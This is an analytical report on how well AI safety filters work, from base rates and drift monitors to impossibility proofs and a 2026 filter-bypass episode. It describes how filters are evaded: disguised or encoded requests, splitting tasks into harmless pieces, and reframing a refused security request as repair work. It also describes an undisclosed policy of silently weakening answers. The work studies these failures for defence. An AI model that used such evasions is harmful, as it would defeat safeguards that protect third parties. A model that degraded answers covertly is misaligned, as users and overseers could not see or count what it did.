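Translated tests can miss what a country prohibits. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test from 17 regulatory documents in 13 language settings, counting Canadian French and the French of France separately. They extracted rules from each document in its original language and wrote prompts to match. Some of the harmless prompts mention prohibited subjects for a legitimate purpose, to catch filters that react to words alone.

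The correct label for a case is also hard to establish. The test included a case only if at least four of five AI models agreed on its label, which removed many borderline cases. Even so, human annotators who spoke the relevant language agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time on average. Because people disagreed with nearly a fifth of the labels, a difference of two or three points between filters doesn't mean much.

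Mixed languages are a further difficulty. *SITO* (2026) examines a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. Tests in each standard language could miss such speech altogether. The EU ban on intimate images will apply to requests in all 24 official EU languages and in every mixture users type, but it doesn't require providers to measure errors in any of them.

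### When the traffic changes

A developer sets a filter's threshold using one kind of traffic. When the traffic later changes, the filter's error rates may change too, even though the classifier is the same. For example, slang shifts, attackers share new tricks, or a chatbot for office workers becomes popular with teenagers. Researchers call such changes drift, or distribution shift.

Drift is hard to notice because the filter keeps returning scores as before. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. The fall goes unnoticed until someone labels a sample of recent messages by hand, which may take days or weeks.

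Leong tested a way to get an earlier warning. A monitor keeps a reference set of the classifier's scores from a normal period and compares them with its most recent 100 or 200 scores. For every possible score x, it computes the share of scores at or below x in each set, and takes the largest difference:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.5 but only 70% of the recent ones are, then D is at least 0.25. When D exceeds a limit, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor needs no labels because it uses only the scores.

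The study tested Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller classifiers that Leong fine-tuned. Each received 500 harmless prompts, then 300 of a different kind. These were paraphrases of harmful requests, requests in Singlish (a form of English spoken in Singapore), long texts containing a harmful passage, known bypasses, or requests with a string of characters that an attacker had optimised to fool a classifier.

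In 86.8% of the 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a comparison stream without a change. The other 13.2% failed because of false alarms, since the monitor raised an alarm in every run. With the shorter window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The monitor took an average of 94 prompts to detect the switch to Singlish from Llama Guard's scores, but about 33 from those of the two smaller classifiers.

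However, these results don't show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the monitor could have succeeded just by detecting the increase in harmful requests. Leong's software also cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless padding in 200 of the 300 long examples.

The monitor did worse in two further tests. When Leong gave one classifier a mixture of harmless material that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. When attack strings made a classifier score harmful requests as safe, the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because the classifier's scores looked like those for ordinary traffic. The paper has a single author and corrects 19 points in its previous version, so its exact figures may change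 again. An alarm from this kind of monitor could prompt an operator to retest a filter, but the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the filter still works.

Leong found that reasoning models acting as judges can also fail silently. They can reach their length limit before giving a verdict, and some software then records a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid score for any of 100 inputs. OpenAI's o3 needed 46 tokens to return a valid score for half of the simple harmless prompts, and 117 for half of the harmful prompts with attack strings. A limit tested only on harmless messages could therefore fail mostly on harmful ones.

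### How often an alarm is right

A change in the proportion of prohibited messages affects precision even if both error rates stay the same. Precision follows from Bayes' rule, which *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting fraudulent websites, gives in this form:

precision = d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

Here d is the share of prohibited items that the filter detects, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate. The numerator is the share of all items that are prohibited and flagged. The denominator adds the share that is harmless but flagged.

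Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations and one in 10,000 is prohibited. A filter with a 95% detection rate catches 950 of the 1,000 prohibited conversations. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are prohibited, is 950 out of about 5,950, or 16%.

The table repeats the calculation with a false positive rate of 0.38% and with a base rate of one in a million. The two false positive rates are Anthropic's refusal figures for its newer and older classifiers, and the base rates are invented.

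| Prohibited conversations | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 950 | 38,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05% | 9 or 10 | 5,000 | 0.19% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.38% | 9 or 10 | 38,000 | 0.025% |

The share of flagged users who did something prohibited ranges from about one in six to one in 4,000, even though both false positive rates look tiny and the detection rate is the same throughout. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the filter in the first row is 99.95% accurate, while a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about rare events in general.

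When 1% of cases are positive, a tool must flag positive cases at a rate at least 99 times that of negative ones for half of its flags to be correct, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime. If one case in 10,000 is positive, the ratio must be at least 9,999. A filter that detects 95% of prohibited conversations would then need a false positive rate below 0.0095%, about a fifth of the lower rate in the table.

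Measurements agree with the formula. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector, which was not a content filter, on three datasets. The detector's precision was 100% and 91% on two datasets where nearly all or most items were positive, but 18.3% on a third where only about one in ten was. Bayes' rule had predicted 17.7% for the third. Using the precision from either of the first two datasets as an estimate for the third would have overstated it about fivefold.

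A filter's precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic it receives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that one detector's precision fell from 11.7% to 3.9% when the harmless cases resembled attacks, even though attacks made up 2% of cases in both tests. A filter on a service for security professionals would receive many harmless cases of this kind.

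A small test can't show that a filter's false positive rate is low enough for these purposes. If a filter makes no mistakes on 1,000 harmless conversations, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.38%, by the usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion. That rate gives the 2.4% precision in the table. Ruling out a rate above 0.05% would take about 7,700 harmless conversations without a false alarm. *SITO* allows for this by calculating precision from the pessimistic end of each interval, at several assumed base rates.

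A second check can improve precision considerably, because it examines only the conversations that the first one flagged. In the first row of the table, 16% of those are prohibited, compared with 0.01% of all conversations. Suppose a second check also detects 95% of prohibited conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If its errors were unrelated to the first filter's, it would leave about 900 true alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 95%. In practice, precision would be lower because the two checks' errors probably overlap.

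If a person does the second check, the number of alarms is itself a problem. Someone who reviewed 100 a day would need 390 working days to review the alarms in the second row of the table, and 39 of every 40 would be false. Reviewers may begin to dismiss alarms, including true ones, without reading them carefully.

### One hundred attempts

A low miss rate can also mislead, because an attacker may try more than once. If a filter misses each attempt with probability m, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

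1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a filter misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. The chance reaches about 50% after 69 attempts, or after 14 if the filter misses 5%. A regulator who read "99% of attacks blocked" as a 1% chance of harm from each attacker would badly underestimate the risk.

However, real attempts are rarely independent. If a user sends the same message 100 times to a classifier that always gives the same verdict, they count as one attempt, and the chance of success stays at 1%. The miss rate also differs between subjects. Suppose a filter misses 2% of attempts on half of all subjects and none on the other half, an average of 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on one subject then has a 43% chance of success, averaged across subjects, rather than 63%. Sharma and colleagues saw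 such differences in their bounty programme. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question in at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, but only four did so for the hardest.

Other kinds of dependence favour the attacker. A person who learns from each refusal makes better attempts. Attackers also share what works, so thousands of people can use a successful wording the day it is published, and the miss rate for that wording may be close to 100%. The developer can respond by closing accounts or patching the filter, since 99 blocked attempts are easy to spot in the logs.

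A single miss isn't always enough to cause harm. One prohibited image of a real person hurts that person at once, while making a chemical weapon requires correct answers to many questions. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a project would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers describe independence as a simplifying assumption, and it makes the filter look more effective than it is, because a universal bypass that worked for one step would probably work for most of the others.

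For intimate images, a regulator would want to know how often individual attempts to get past the filter succeed. For weapons, it would be more useful to know how long a skilled person needs to find a method that works repeatedly.

### Who bears each error

How accurate a filter needs to be depends on what happens to the people it flags, so the same filter could be accurate enough for sending safety messages but far too inaccurate for reporting people to the police. In the example with 16% precision, the filter flags 5,950 people, about 5,000 of whom did nothing prohibited. If the service shows everyone flagged a gentle message about safety or a helpline number, those 5,000 lose a few seconds. If it reports everyone flagged to the police, those 5,000 may face an investigation along with the other 950.

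*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that a bank defending against impersonation may accept many false alarms if each one only leads to a callback before a large transfer, but not if each one blocks a routine call. The paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, because operators rarely know the true rate.

The comparison can be made more exact. Let p be the precision, B the benefit of acting on a correct alarm and C the harm of acting on a false one. Acting on every alarm does more good than harm only if

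B / C > (1 − p) / p

At a precision of 16%, the benefit must be at least 5.3 times the harm. At 2.4%, it must be 40 times the harm, and at 0.19%, more than 500 times. Offering a helpline number to someone at risk of suicide may well meet even the 500-fold threshold. Closing someone's account because of one flag probably doesn't, unless the suspected harm is very serious. Legal rights may also rule out some actions, however favourable the ratio.

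The two kinds of error usually harm different people. A false alarm harms the user, who loses an answer, an account or some privacy. False alarms affect chemists, security researchers and perhaps speakers of certain languages more than other users. A miss usually harms someone outside the conversation, such as the woman in a fake nude image or the victim of a poisoning. Suicide is an exception, because a miss may also harm the user.

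The company that sets the threshold suffers only part of the harm from either kind of error. Wrongly blocked customers complain or leave, which gives it a reason to limit false alarms. Victims of a miss are often not its customers, and without a law it may lose nothing when they are harmed. Legislators can correct this by penalising misses, but a heavy penalty on misses alone gives the company a reason to block far more than it should. The European ban on intimate images penalises inadequate safeguards but not the refusal of lawful requests. China's reference methods limit both of the model's errors, but would still allow it to refuse one in 20 permitted questions.

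## Are there harmful requests that no separate filter can catch?

A developer can lower a filter's miss rate with a larger classifier, better training examples or a lower threshold. Cryptographers have proved that, for some models, no amount of effort could bring the rate to zero without blocking everything, though the proof relies on assumptions that limit how far the result applies. A simpler obstacle is that the text of a request often doesn't reveal whether its author means harm.

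### Messages that a filter can't tell apart

The main result comes from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. It relies on computational indistinguishability, a standard idea in cryptography. Imagine that someone tosses a coin and, depending on the result, draws a message from one of two collections. A program reads the message and guesses which collection it came from. The collections are computationally indistinguishable if every program within a given limit on computing time guesses correctly with a probability of at most

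1/2 + μ

where μ is too small to matter in practice. The messages may still differ completely in what they ask for, and a program with enough time could tell them apart.

Suppose one collection contains harmless requests and the other contains disguised harmful ones. A filter flags a share f of the harmless requests and a share d of the disguised ones. If its verdict serves as the guess, it is right with probability ½·d + ½·(1 − f), which equals ½ + (d − f)/2. Indistinguishability therefore implies

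d − f ≤ 2μ

The filter flags disguised harmful requests barely more often than harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would catch about five disguised requests in 10,000. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because a filter that caught 95% of the disguised requests would also block about 95% of the harmless ones.

### A lock that takes time to open

The proof constructs such messages using a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. The puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. Its creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n and chooses a starting number r. The solver has to square r and keep the remainder after dividing by n, then do the same to that remainder, and so on for t steps. Each step requires the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't help.

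The puzzle's creator has a shortcut because they know the two primes that multiply to give n. In a small example with n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, which amounts to calculating 2 to the power of 1,024, and ends with 16. The creator can replace the exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody knows a fast way to find them from n.

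The proof assumes that such puzzles are as slow to solve as they appear. Cryptographers consider this plausible but haven't proved it. A large quantum computer would break the 1996 version, but newer versions rely on a problem that researchers hope is hard even for quantum computers.

### What the theorems cover

For input filters, Ball and colleagues assume that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. The filter's developers may have trained it by querying the model, but the filter can't read the model's parameters. The filter also has to let through harmless requests from a varied source. They then construct a model and a set of harmful requests, each locked in a puzzle and hidden in text that looks like a harmless request. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't have time even to detect the puzzle.

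The user and the model don't need to share a secret, so anyone could send such a request. If they do share one, or if the model publishes an encryption key, related theorems show that even far more powerful filters can't catch some harmful requests.

The theorem for output filters allows the filter to read both the question and the answer and to use more computing power than the model, but it assumes that harm is hard to recognise. A measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult determines how harmful an answer is, and computing it may take far longer than either of them runs. A model can then give answers with harmful consequences that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. The paper gives the everyday example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client.

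This theorem doesn't apply when harm is easy to recognise from the answer, a limit stated in the paper. Harm is probably easy to recognise in a plainly written recipe for a known nerve agent, but it may not be easy to recognise in new software or in a plan whose effects depend on how other people respond.

A filter could also rewrite every request to try to destroy anything hidden in it. Watermarks are hidden patterns that let a developer prove that its model wrote a text. According to Ball and colleagues, if a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, so can a hidden instruction. No known watermark survives all edits, so the theorem would not cover a filter that rewrote requests heavily enough, but such a filter might also change what honest users had asked.

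### From the theorems to "judgment"

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters cannot make a model safe without access to its architecture and weights. They also put this philosophically, arguing that "an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". By "aligned" they mean that a system's outputs are consistent with human preferences. In the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), they moved the philosophical claim to an appendix. They argue in the main text that developers should spend at least as much on safety as on capability, and that government auditors should have access to a model's weights.

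This advice goes further than the proofs. The input theorem shows that a much faster filter can fail, but not that an equally powerful one with full access would succeed. The output theorem applies even to filters with more computing power than the model, so matching the model's would not be enough. The 2025 version also points out that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to align the filter.

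Both versions apply the argument to the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and others, a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals, and could serve as a guardrail for systems that do. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it checks. One possible answer is that the untrusted system can act, while the guardrail is designed not to. The theorems still mean that the guardrail's developers couldn't promise it would catch every dangerous request or plan.

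### When a rule depends on meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes an earlier argument that doesn't need time-lock puzzles. It distinguishes rules about a text's form from rules about its meaning. Software can check exactly whether a text contains a word from a list. But whether a program would act as malware depends on what it does when it runs, and that question is undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

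Some arguments that no separate filter can catch every harmful request rely on Rice's theorem of 1953, and a simple case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a filter could tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a user's files. If we add a final instruction to delete the files to a program that otherwise deletes nothing, the new program deletes them if and only if the original program finishes. The filter could therefore tell whether the original program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

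Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also rules out only a perfect filter. A filter could still be right about almost every program that people actually submit, or it could refuse any program it can't verify. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) calls the second approach "conservative exclusion" and asks what follows if the excluded material is needed for safety. For example, a security team may need exploit code to test its own network.

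Their second result does apply to texts of limited length. If the user and the model share a code that the filter doesn't know, any innocent-looking answer could be an encoded version of a prohibited one. A filter that had to treat the encoded version like the original would then have to allow every answer or none. This assumes that the filter sees only the answer. The peer-reviewed version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that the strict result doesn't cover checks that examine inputs and outputs together, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier.

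### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

Even a filter that judged every answer correctly could fail to prevent misuse, because harmless answers can be combined into something harmful. Backup software often includes code that encrypts files, but so does ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. If a user requests the components of ransomware in separate conversations, a filter that checks one conversation at a time never examines them together. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fiction, in which several robots each perform an innocent step in a poisoning.

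The user still has to know which pieces to request and how to assemble them. A chatbot that will print any letter of the alphabet can supply every letter in a weapon recipe, but this helps only someone who already has the recipe. The danger is greatest when the pieces contain most of the expertise needed and assembling them takes little more.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested this with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. They selected questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe and used the same filter to protect a large model. A smaller model then tried to learn the answers, either through harmless-looking subquestions or with a conventional bypass. The researchers scored the information it gained as

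p_after · log(p_after / p_before)

where p is the probability that the smaller model assigned to the correct answer. If this rose from 25% to 75%, the score would be about 0.82 with natural logarithms. The subquestions yielded more information than the bypass in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. They also triggered the filter less often, at most 0.34 times per attack on average, although a typical attack involved six exchanges. Answering multiple-choice questions is still a long way from making a weapon.

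The paper also proves that any defence that limits this leakage makes the model less useful to honest users. One such defence sometimes returns an empty answer, with a probability that depends on how much a full answer could reveal. Its guarantee holds only for a limited number of questions, so the defence would also have to cap the number of questions.

A company can analyse each account over time, but not what the same person asks elsewhere. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) divided tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The combination produced hacking scripts, explicit images and other harmful material at much higher rates than either model alone. The method didn't require the capable model to produce a prohibited answer, so a filter on its output would have had nothing to block.

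### The same words from different people

A third limit can be shown without a theorem. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for exploit code, and ten of them are criminals while the rest are professionals. A filter that reads only the text can block every request, answer every request, or refuse some at random, in which case it refuses criminals and professionals at the same rate on average. As with the disguised requests, the detection rate equals the false positive rate, but here more computing power wouldn't help because the text doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two groups.

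Users may lie when they explain their purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests detecting every request for a dual-use capability, one with both legitimate and harmful uses, and then using a separate method to distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones. It also suggests that users could prove a qualification, such as certification as a cybersecurity expert, but it describes such proposals as hypothetical.

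*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system that refuses borderline requests by default. In its example, the system answers a question about the surface proteins of viruses only after checking that the user has a biosafety certificate. The certificate gives the company information that no text classifier could extract from the question. The title is too strong, however, since credentials can be stolen and a certified biologist can have bad intentions. Default refusals would also exclude students and amateurs who have no certificate.

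AI agents face a related problem, because whether an action is harmful can depend on the context of the request. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites research in which prompt-injection classifiers did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated this context. The researchers argued that a fixed policy would either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests.

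### How far the proofs reach

The input theorem proves that fast filters fail for some models, but not for every model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes more broadly that there will always be a way through any filter, which may be true but doesn't follow from the proof. The model in the proof searches for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside them. An ordinary chatbot has no built-in procedure for doing this, so an attacker would have to teach it one, perhaps in instructions that a filter could detect.

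Ball and colleagues have a good reply for the important case where an outside body designs a filter without knowing how the model works. That body needs the filter to work for every model it might protect, so a single counterexample defeats the guarantee. The reply is weaker when a developer trains both the model and the filter and can examine them together.

The 2025 version acknowledges that its model is contrived, but notes that flaws which once looked artificial have led to real attacks. Its example is the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in programs on Ethereum, a blockchain platform. Some direct evidence also comes from chatbots. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers inspired by the theorem got prohibited answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by disguising requests in a way that the models could decode but their filters couldn't.

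The 2026 version tested two small filters on 1,097 known bypass prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. Simple disguises raised Llama Guard 2's figure to between 66% and 88%, depending on the disguise. These experiments show that a gap in ability between filter and model matters in practice. The requests were not necessarily undetectable, though, because a developer can train a filter to recognise or block simple codes, as Anthropic did.

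Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, report that harmful outputs became rarer as filters used more computation, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model they tested. This is weak evidence for a permanent limit. They judged harm by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs may have been harmless texts that contained those keywords. Their filters were also simple, and a better one might have lowered the rate further.

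Developers can change several of the assumptions behind these arguments, though each change leaves a gap.

| Change to the safeguard | Assumption it removes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A filter as powerful as the model | The filter has much less computing power | Answers whose harm appears only when someone acts on them |
| A classifier that reads activations | The filter has no access to the model's workings | Harmful activity that the classifier hasn't learned to recognise |
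| Judging question and answer together | The filter doesn't know about a code the user taught the model | Harmless pieces requested in separate conversations |
| Account history and rate limits | The filter sees each request alone, and questions are unlimited | Requests spread across accounts or companies |
| Verified users | The filter doesn't know who is asking | Stolen credentials and qualified people who mean harm |

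Activation classifiers are perhaps the most promising change for disguised requests, because the model has to decode a hidden instruction, as it does a cipher, before acting on it. Neither group proved that this approach fails, but Glukhov and colleagues doubt that it could provide a guarantee, because activation classifiers can make mistakes like any other classifier.

### What it would mean to "prevent" an output

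A law could require a provider to prevent an output altogether. If the law were read literally, no provider of a general-purpose chatbot could currently prove that it had complied. Even if the chatbot passed every available test, a request that nobody had tried might still produce the output.

Such a law could still work as a rule about who pays. Strict product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution, and a legislature could treat prohibited outputs the same way. The impossibility results don't count against that approach, but they are a serious objection to a law that bans any system whose provider can't guarantee perfect prevention, because the provider would have to withdraw the system or restrict it severely. Glukhov and colleagues describe one such restriction, which lets the model return only texts from a pre-approved list. That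 might suit a chatbot that directs people to a crisis line, but it would remove most of the value of a general assistant.

A provider can produce the evidence that a duty to take reasonable measures requires, such as test results and a record of how it responded to known bypasses. The European ban on intimate images combines the two approaches, since safeguards must be "reasonable and adequate" and must also "reliably prevent" the material. If "reliably" meant "without exception", the reference to reasonable safeguards would have little purpose. A court could more sensibly read the word as requiring a high level of protection against foreseeable requests.

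Providers shouldn't be able to use the theorems to excuse ordinary failures. The theorems don't prevent a filter from catching a plainly worded request to undress a person in an uploaded photograph. A court could ask whether the request that got through was plainly worded, used a known bypass, or was one that no practical filter could have distinguished from a harmless request. The impossibility argument would help the provider only in the last case, and even then the court could ask why the provider relied on a filter alone.

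A provider's liability also depends on what exactly the law requires it to prevent. If the law requires it to prevent prohibited outputs, the provider doesn't break the law when someone assembles a harmful program from permitted answers. If the law requires it to prevent its model from assisting a crime, the provider could be liable for answers that were harmless on their own and that it had no practical way to connect. Legislators who want to cover such cases could require providers to look for suspicious patterns across an account. Providers can do this, but it involves more surveillance of users.

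## What happened when the US government restricted a model whose filter had been bypassed?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released them, because officials had learned of a way past one of Fable 5's filters. A legislature can decide in advance what a provider has to prevent and how reliably, but the government acted without any such standard. Anthropic and the government then disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and they had no agreed way to measure it.

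### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June at the same price. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity filters, and only a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Its classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Flagged requests were sent to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

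The case for releasing Fable 5 to the public therefore depended on its filters. In April, Anthropic had withheld an earlier model of this class from general release because it was so good at finding security holes. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 now largely because it had more confidence in its guardrails. If the cybersecurity filters failed completely, any subscriber would have the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

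Anthropic's evidence for the filters was fairly strong, though it comes from the company's own announcement. Outside testers in a bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass. One unnamed partner sent single harmful requests, some using one of 30 published bypass techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief initial test. Anthropic wrote that such bypasses are probably impossible to rule out, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale.

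### The safety margin

After the episode, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity filter should and should not block. It has four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block |
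| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, repairing simple or known vulnerabilities | Allow, with some false positives |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. This margin covers much of the third category and some of the fourth, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the company reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that its newer weapons classifier flagged, because one session can contain many queries and Fable 5's filters covered more subjects.

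A wide margin also gives some protection against bypasses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of bypass. A minor bypass gets an answer that the filter should have blocked but that lies inside the margin and is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers every bypass of Fable 5 reported up to 30 June to be minor.

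The distinction is sensible, but it complicates any rule that counts bypasses. Blocking a larger number of harmless requests gives testers more chances to get something the filter was meant to stop. A regulator who counted reported bypasses without checking what they unlocked would therefore penalise the more cautious developer.

### Complaints about the filters

Users began complaining within hours of the release. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

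Most of the anger concerned a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card. If Fable 5's safeguards detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, the model would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "appalling", and some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. On 10 June, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

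A hidden safeguard is a problem even if it affects few people, because nobody outside the company can count its errors. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or a classifier wrongly flagged the question, so they have nothing specific to report. An outside tester who gets a weakened answer might also record that the filter missed the request, when it had detected it.

### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

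*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from interviews with more than half a dozen people on different sides. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get cybersecurity help that Fable 5's filters should have blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject. At their suggestion, he then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

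The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. This included foreigners in the United States, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their home country. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

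The order formally applied only to foreigners, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. The rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and people who query Fable 5 don't receive its parameters or source code. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a foreign company extract the model's abilities from its answers. According to the essay, this is a considerable stretch, because potential access isn't a release under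 the department's own rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also challenged the order.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick explained in his letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. When members asked who had done the analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body.

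Other officials made stronger accusations with less evidence. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official who accused Anthropic of not taking the problem seriously. It also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said officials gave no details in their first call.

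The government's concern was reasonable, because Anthropic itself had said that a model of this class was too dangerous for the public without strong filters, and testers got past one within days. If the workaround had unlocked everything the filters were meant to block, waiting for a full investigation could have given attackers weeks of access. But the public statements don't establish that the workaround unlocked that much. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis of the order and the technical evaluation behind it, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

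Anthropic objected that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same ones. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code that demonstrated how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic is the only source for these comparisons.

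Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security company Luta Security, partly supports Anthropic's position. She read the report on the bypass at Anthropic's request and says the company isn't paying her. According to her account in The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 refused an explicit request to check deliberately insecure code for security problems, but complied when the testers presented the task as ordinary repair work. The testers then did some steps by hand. She considered this "the model working as intended" for defence. She also found the technique easy, according to Fortune (2026), but judged that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

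Anthropic's comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which were apparently simple. The same technique might also have worked on harder code, where Fable 5 can find vulnerabilities that other models can't. Finding out would require trying it on tasks that only a model of this class can do. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its account of the review doesn't describe such a test.

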